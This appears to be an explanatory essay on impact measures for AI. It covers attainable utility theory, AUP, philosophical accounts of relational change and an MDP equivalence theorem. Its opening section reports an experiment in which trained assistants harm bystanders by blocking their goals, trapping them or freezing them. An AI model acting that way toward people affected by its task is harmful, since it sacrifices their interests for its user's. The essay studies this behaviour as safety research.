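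The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
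| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant didn't always do more damage. Among those trained to empower the user, the assistants that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than those that could only push or pull nearby ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the more capable assistants had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. The power to freeze the bystander affected the two kinds of assistant very differently. The researchers think that an assistant trying to infer the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other kind already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to do this.

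Some assistants that could only push boxes harmed bystanders by standing on their goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because freeing them would not have helped the user. This counts as harm only because the assistant was compared with a random one, which might have moved the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, as in AUP, leaving the box alone would cause no loss. The percentages count how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost.

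Yang and colleagues argue that AUP could miss this kind of harm because it tracks the assistant's abilities, and an assistant standing on the bystander's goal can still move anywhere. They tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment instead. The assistant trained only for the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. In 52 percent of those 106, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each person. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which gets harder with more bystanders.

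## Whether impact is a property of the world

When an assistant pushes a box aside, the push may help the user, trap a bystander and leave the assistant as able as it was before. It has no single impact, because each of them gains or loses a different amount. Defining impact as change in attainable utility (AU) leads to this result by a short argument:

1. An event's impact is the change it makes to an agent's AU.
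2. An agent's AU depends on the agent as well as on its surroundings.
3. An event therefore has no impact apart from some agent.

The examples of floods and earthquakes leave little doubt that attainable utility depends on the agent, so impact defined as a change in attainable utility does too. Anyone who thinks that impact belongs to events themselves has to reject the definition. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) defends the definition and accepts that impact depends on the agent, describing it as "a thing that happens to agents" and not to the world itself.

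### Stars, bonuses and crises of belief

Turner used to believe that impact was closely related to change in the identities of objects, as when a vase becomes a red vase. The post lists counterexamples that Turner thought of in three minutes. Someone who loses their keys, gets stuck in a locked room or fails a critical exam may suffer a large impact, although almost every object around them keeps its identity.

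The opposite case is a vast physical change that matters to nobody. In a separate discussion, Turner compared rotating a huge, permanently unreachable shell of the universe by 180 degrees with ruining everything on Earth except what people need to survive. Relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, gives the rotation the highest possible score, because every state people can reach afterwards has the shell in a different position. Measured by AU, ruining the Earth is far worse.

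The example is persuasive, but "inaccessible" already refers to someone's abilities. Kaj Sotala made a similar point in a comment on TurnTrout's post. Moving a pile of money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to a person who wants to spend it, because it was already out of reach. But an agent with a rocket that can get to the Moon and no further would lose access to the money.

An event can also matter to people who can do nothing about it. Another of Turner's examples is the news that humans are being tortured on a distant planet called Iniron, which would feel like a big deal to people on Earth. The jumbled stars have no impact because people can't use them and also don't care where they are, but someone who wanted the stars to stay in place would lose something.

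Ricardo Meneghin, another commenter, doubted that the jumbling should count as a huge change, because a useful agent doesn't track every atom. Its model of the world emphasizes what matters for its plans, so a measure of change within that model would ignore distant stars and displaced air. This saves the state-based approach by letting each agent choose how to describe the state, so two agents with different models would again get different answers. Turner had anticipated a similar proposal, to weight states by how much people care about them, and called it the AU theory "with extra steps".

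Turner's other evidence concerns ontologies, which are people's ideas of what the world consists of. Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who has no idea what matter is as to someone who knows about atoms. But a person might read some physics and conclude that love can't exist because there are only particles. In a crisis like this, people become unsure what is a big deal. Turner remembered going through one two years earlier, and wrote that impact went back to normal when it ended.

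Together, these observations are a problem for the view that felt impact depends directly on the state of the world. If this dependence changes with a person's ontology, ignorance of physics should disturb their sense of how much the bonus matters, but it doesn't. If the dependence stays the same, we can't explain why a crisis over what has value does disturb that sense. AU explains both results, because physics rarely affects what people can get, while someone who doubts that anything has value can't tell whether there is anything to gain or lose.

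This is weaker evidence than the example of the stars. It depends on how Turner and some readers expect to feel, and it counts only against theories tied to one description of matter. A commenter called jollybard objected that a new ontology doesn't make words like "cat" and "vase" meaningless, because people translate them. A measure that counted vases and bank balances would also still work after the discovery of atoms. Turner replied that translation was a big part of the post's point.

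Sotala's example from American law shows how goals can guide the translation. Landowners traditionally controlled everything above their land, however high. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the air a public highway. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1946 because the old rule would have exposed every transcontinental flight to countless trespass claims. The law's new description of land reflected what people wanted to do on the ground and in the air.

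Daniel Filan asked why Turner was analysing the word "impact" instead of collecting cases of AI systems doing harm and looking for what they have in common. Turner answered that he did so mostly for exposition, and that people's intuitions about impact lead naturally to what they want from a low-impact AI. Filan's question still matters because the thought experiments show only that change in attainable utility explains how big a deal something is better than physical change does. An astronomer who wants to know how different the sky looks is asking about something else, which is a property of the world's state.

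### Three positions

Impact could be a relation between an event and an agent, and still be as factual as a stone being too heavy for someone to lift. If so, we can give up on measuring physical change without concluding that impact is only a matter of opinion.

| Position | What determines the size of an impact | Can it differ between agents? | Can an agent be wrong about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
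| Impact belongs to the change in the world's state | How different the world is afterwards | No | Yes |
| Impact is in the eye of the beholder | What each agent feels or believes | Yes | No |
| Impact is a relation between event and agent | What the agent could achieve before and after | Yes | Yes |

A 40-kilogram stone may be too heavy for a girl to lift but not for her mother. The girl may be certain that she can lift it and be wrong. If she grows and trains for ten years, she may become able to lift it, although its weight has not changed. Impact also depends on the agent and is still a matter of fact. The flood that destroyed the bridge reduced the walker's attainable utility by 1 and the boat owner's by 0.1, and a stranger with no interest in the market could check both figures.

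The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Change* (2002) mentions the Greek philosopher Herakleitos, who described the sea as life-preserving to fish and deadly to humans. Both descriptions can be true because they concern different animals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *2-Place and 1-Place Words* explains how people come to overlook such relations. A building is on the left or right side of the road only relative to a direction of travel. People who always drive the same way could easily treat "left" as a fact about the building. Once they name the direction, even drivers going the other way can agree with them. "The impact of the flood" leaves out the agent in much the same way, which causes little confusion among people with similar abilities.

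On this view, impact still depends on the physical world, which includes the walker's legs as well as the bridge. Both help determine what the walker can achieve. Turner compares attainable utility to a calculator's output. The state of the world determines what the calculator displays, but the sum isn't about the state of the world.

Turner describes impact as "subjectively objective", a phrase from Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective*. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it after it lands. A person who hasn't seen it gives heads a probability of 0.5, while a friend who glimpsed it might say 0.6. The probability depends on what each person knows, but neither can change it by wishing. Someone who feels 90 percent sure of winning a lottery with a hundred million tickets won't win any more often. Yudkowsky recommends a habit of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who always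 wrote the background information into a probability, as in P(*A* | *I*). Writing impact as *I*(event; agent, goal) similarly shows which agent and goal it depends on.

The comparison with probability works best if AU means what an agent believes it can achieve, since that belief also depends on the agent's information. Bounded ability, which is what the agent could achieve with the plans it would actually find, is more like the weight of the stone. The traveller's bounded ability falls when a thief empties the tin, whether or not the traveller knows.

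Yudkowsky also suggests a rough test, that something is subjective if a person can change it just by thinking differently. Bounded ability seems subjective by this test, because an agent that solves the sum painted on a safe can then open it. But solving the sum has changed the agent, as training changed the girl, whereas merely believing it can open the safe would not make the agent any more able to do so.

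Goals about things that don't exist are a harder problem for the relational view. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that some people believe in ghosts and may want them to be happy. If AU is what such a person expects to achieve, a machine could keep it high by deceiving them. If AU is how happy the person can actually make the ghosts, it's unclear which actions would preserve it. Turner agreed that the formal definitions weren't good enough to serve as an explicit objective. One could measure the person's ability to leave food out for the ghosts every evening, but that is a different goal from making the ghosts happy.

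### Affordances and changes in relation

The psychologist James Gibson invented the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson explains that a flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is different for a child and an adult. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a heavy animal. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Gibson argues that affordances are real even though we have to measure them relative to the animal.

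Like bounded ability, an affordance doesn't depend on what the animal believes. In an experiment Gibson describes, researchers extended a sturdy sheet of glass over the edge of a drop. Many crawling babies patted the glass but wouldn't move onto it, although it would have held them. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake, acting as if the way were open when it isn't.

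An affordance, unlike impact, stays the same when the observer's needs change. In Gibson's example, a postbox affords posting letters to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system, even on days when they have nothing to post. If the council removes the postbox, all of them lose the affordance, but only those who will want to post something lose AU for their own goals. The closest match to an affordance is therefore AU for a stated goal. For example, an agent has AU for getting a letter to an aunt whether or not it wants to write to her. AU also has a size, whereas we can't work out how much anyone would lose without a surface just from knowing that it affords sitting.

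A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that anything happens to an agent when its AU falls. If the walker is asleep at home when the flood destroys the bridge, the walker's body and mind stay the same. Philosophers call any change in the descriptions that are true of a thing a "Cambridge change", a term Peter Geach introduced in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who becomes a brother when his mother has a second son, though his height, memories and character stay the same. Duncombe's *Relative Change* discusses Plato's example of Socrates becoming shorter than young Theaetetus because Theaetetus grows. Theaetetus would also change his relation to every other person in the world by moving one metre.

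Some philosophers deny that anything really happens in such cases. First Things' *Cambridge Non-Events* describes a dispute about Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died. Jaegwon Kim argued that her widowhood depended on his death without being an effect of it. Paul Helm replied in 1975 that merely Cambridge events aren't events. If Helm is right, the flood may not have done anything to the sleeping walker either.

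Duncombe presents the underlying problem as three plausible claims that can't all be true:

- No relative changes are intrinsic changes.
- Only intrinsic changes are proper changes.
- Some relative changes are proper changes.

According to Duncombe, Plato holds that some relative changes are intrinsic, Aristotle holds that no relative changes are proper, and the Stoics hold that some proper changes are not intrinsic. Turner's definition fits best with the Stoic answer. In *Cambridge changes revisited*, Weberman also argues that some purely relational changes are genuine, on the grounds that things such as social phenomena have properties that don't reduce to physical ones.

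Impact is easier to defend than Cambridge change in general because it affects what would happen if the agent acted. Socrates can still do nearly everything he could do before Theaetetus outgrew him, but a walker who sets out for the market after the flood won't get there, even if nothing about the walker has changed. A change in relations counts as an impact only if it alters an agent's prospects, so the definition excludes most of the trivial cases that make people suspicious of Cambridge change.

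### What the equivalence theorem leaves out

Turner also proved a theorem about finite, deterministic Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which each action in a given state always has the same result. In these MDPs, we can work out the AUs for all possible goals from the map of which states lead to which, and vice versa. This might seem to make AU a property of the world again.

To get from the map to the AUs, Turner lists how much time an agent spends in each state along each possible path, with later turns discounted. For example, if a robot in room B of the corridor walks to room D and stays there, its path scores 1 for B, 0.9 for C and 8.1 for D when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The AU for a goal is the score of the best available path:

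$$V_R^*(s)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}(s)}\ \sum_{s'}f(s')\,R(s')$$

Here *F*(*s*) is the set of paths open from state *s*, *f*(*s′*) is the discounted time that a path spends in state *s′*, and *R*(*s′*) is the number of points the goal awards for each turn there.

To get back to the map, we need only one simple goal for each state, which is to be in that state. The corridor's AUs are as follows:

| Robot's position | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
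|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| Room B | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Room C | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Room D | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Two rooms are next to each other exactly where the table has a 9, so someone who had never seen the corridor could draw it from these numbers. In general, an agent can move from state *s* to a different state *j* in one turn if and only if

$$V_j^*(s)=\gamma\,V_j^*(j)$$

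because the agent then gets everything it would get by starting in *j*, one turn later. It can stay in *j* if and only if its AU there for being in *j* is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the corridor.

Turner took the theorem as support for thinking of AUs as a "dual" of the world's state, containing the same information with a different emphasis. But an MDP describes more than the world, because it includes the set of actions of one particular agent.

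Suppose someone has locked the door between rooms C and D. From room C, the AU for being in D is 0 for a robot without a key, 8.1 for a robot that needs a turn to use its key, and 9 for a robot that can pass through walls. Reconstructing the map from each robot's AUs gives three different maps of the same corridor. The keyless robot's map has no route from C to D. The map for the robot with the key has a route with one stop, where the robot is still in C but the door is open. The map for the robot that can pass through walls has a direct route.

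The theorem therefore can't distinguish a change in the world from a change in the agent. If the town rebuilds the bridge, the walker's map gains a route from home to the market. If the walker instead buys a reliable boat that crosses just as quickly, the map gains the same route, even though the river hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the walker's AUs could not tell which had happened.

The theorem also requires AUs for enough goals to cover the whole map. A robot that cares only about room D has AUs of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 in the four rooms, and these would be the same if there were also a cupboard off room B. The AUs for every possible goal contain all the information in the model, but jumbling the stars changes some of them, because one possible goal is to have every star in its old place. The AUs for people's actual goals don't change when the stars are jumbled, but they leave out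 much of the map.

A description that didn't favour any one agent would have to be a rule that maps an agent's body and equipment to the MDP that agent faces. An event such as the flood changes that rule, and everyone could in principle agree on how. In that sense the flood's effects on agents are a property of the world, but the flood has a separate impact for each kind of agent and goal rather than one overall size.

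### Agreement across goals, not across capabilities

Objective impact affects agents in a given situation whatever their goals, but it still depends on their abilities. Whether an event counts as objective impact can differ for agents with different abilities, so the concept does not give an event a single size for all agents.

Suppose a person and a computer program on Earth could each achieve any one of 1,000 goals, 50 of which require the Earth to exist. The program also has a copy on Mars. If an asteroid destroys the Earth, the person dies and can't achieve any of them, but the program can still achieve the 950 that don't require the Earth. The asteroid therefore has an objective impact on the person but only a value impact on the program, because the program loses something only if its goal is one of the 50. This counts the two copies as one agent, which seems reasonable if they share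 a goal and either can carry it out.

A commenter on *Value Impact* suggested that objective impact comes from what is useful for most goals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. That is probably right for agents of one kind, but different agents need different resources and stay alive in different ways. Another commenter described being admitted to a doctoral programme at Berkeley, which mattered mainly because it offered a chance to learn about AI alignment and spend time with friends. Neither happened automatically, so a less able or less sociable student with the same goals might have gained much less from the same offer.

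It's hard to find an event that would have an impact on agents of every capability. If the event only rearranges matter, we can imagine an agent powerful enough to put everything back at once. The best candidates involve goals about the past. If an agent wants a particular vase never to break, and the vase breaks, the agent loses whatever chance it had of achieving that goal, however powerful it is. But an agent that just wants a vase can get another.

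This suggests that impacts that are the same for agents with different abilities tend to depend on the agents having a particular goal, while impacts that are the same across goals tend to depend on the agents having limited abilities. The closest thing to an exception might be the loss of something that every physical agent needs for almost every goal, such as usable energy. Even then, an agent that already had no chance of achieving its goal would lose no attainable utility.

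A claim that an event affects everyone therefore has to specify a range of agents. For a set of agents *K*, a set of goals *G* and a smallest change ε that we care about, we could count the share of cases in which the event makes at least that much difference:

$$\text{breadth}(e)=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(k,g)\text{ with }|I(e;k,g)|\ge\varepsilon}{\text{number of pairs }(k,g)}$$

For the goal of reaching the market, the flood's impacts on the three neighbours were 0, −1 and −0.1. If ε is 0.05, the flood affects two thirds of them, and if ε is 0.5, it affects one third. If *K* contains all the people and organisations that now exist, an asteroid strike would score close to 1 for almost any reasonable list of goals. The score could fall as agents with new abilities were added to *K*, even if the asteroid were just as dangerous to people as before.

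### A tautology, a taxi and a dead planet

Readers of *Attainable Utility Theory* raised several objections to the definition. One struggled to see how the claim that nothing is a big deal unless it affects one's ability to get what one wants could avoid being a tautology, a statement true because of what its words mean. Turner agreed that it was a tautology but argued that it was still worth stating, because almost all earlier writing on impact had concentrated on vases and other objects and hadn't acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

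The reply is fair, since a definition can be useful even if it's obvious once stated. But Turner also claims that the definition matches what people find important, and that claim could be false. A defender could treat whatever feels important as something the person wants, but then no example could count against the theory, and it would no longer explain anything. To test it fairly, we have to decide what an agent wants before asking how the event feels.

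A taxi driver who likes all addresses equally is one test of the definition, because a new address changes the driver's plans but not their attainable utility. The reader who raised the example thought that defining impact by "how well" we can get what we want was too narrow, because it reduces every change to a movement up or down. People also say "this is my life now" about changes that are neither better nor worse. Turner accepted that one could study how much plans change, but said this wasn't the subject of the posts.

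Plans and AU can change independently. If all fares rise by a tenth, the driver may follow the same routes and be better off. Turner is therefore entitled to define impact by either one. But suppose an AI system moved everyone in a town to new jobs and houses that served their goals exactly as well as the old ones. Their AU wouldn't change, although many of them would say that the system had greatly disrupted their lives. Turner could answer that people are attached to their homes and routines, so the new ones aren't really as good. This is often true, but if a defender assumes such an attachment whenever someone complains, the definition becomes a tautology.

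The taxi example also depends on considering only the driver's own goal. If the address is in the north of the city, the driver becomes better placed to see a friend there and worse placed to see one in the south. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which tracks goals that the agent isn't pursuing, could register a change that the definition alone leaves out.

Another reader proposed a planet of aliens whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by the observer's moral standards. The observer learns that something vaporised the planet long ago. Nobody could have helped the aliens, and the news doesn't change the observer's plans or expected utility. The reader said the news would still feel momentous, and suggested that the feeling of impact is only a proxy for an event's effect on our values and our ability to achieve them. Turner replied that under those assumptions the news wouldn't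 feel impactful, only like learning a new fact, and added that such cases are hard to settle without access to the other person's emotions.

That reply is a weak defence, because it leaves two people reporting different feelings. The relational view has a better one, since it lets us ask whom the event affected. The destruction of the planet had an enormous impact on the aliens, who lost everything they could have achieved, and none on an observer whose goals it neither helped nor harmed. People can recognise that an event was terrible for someone else even if it didn't change their own prospects, just as they can see that a stone is too heavy for a child. The observer may well be responding to what the aliens lost.

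Even if the observer's goals already include the aliens' losses and these cancel out, the amounts on each side can be very large. If a million aliens each lose a life worth 1 to the observer and another million each lose a life worth −1, the sum is zero, as it would be if the planet had always been empty. Someone who cared only about the sum would have no reason to find the news momentous. Most people probably care about more than the sum, so when they imagine the planet's destruction, they may be drawing on values that the example asks them to set aside.
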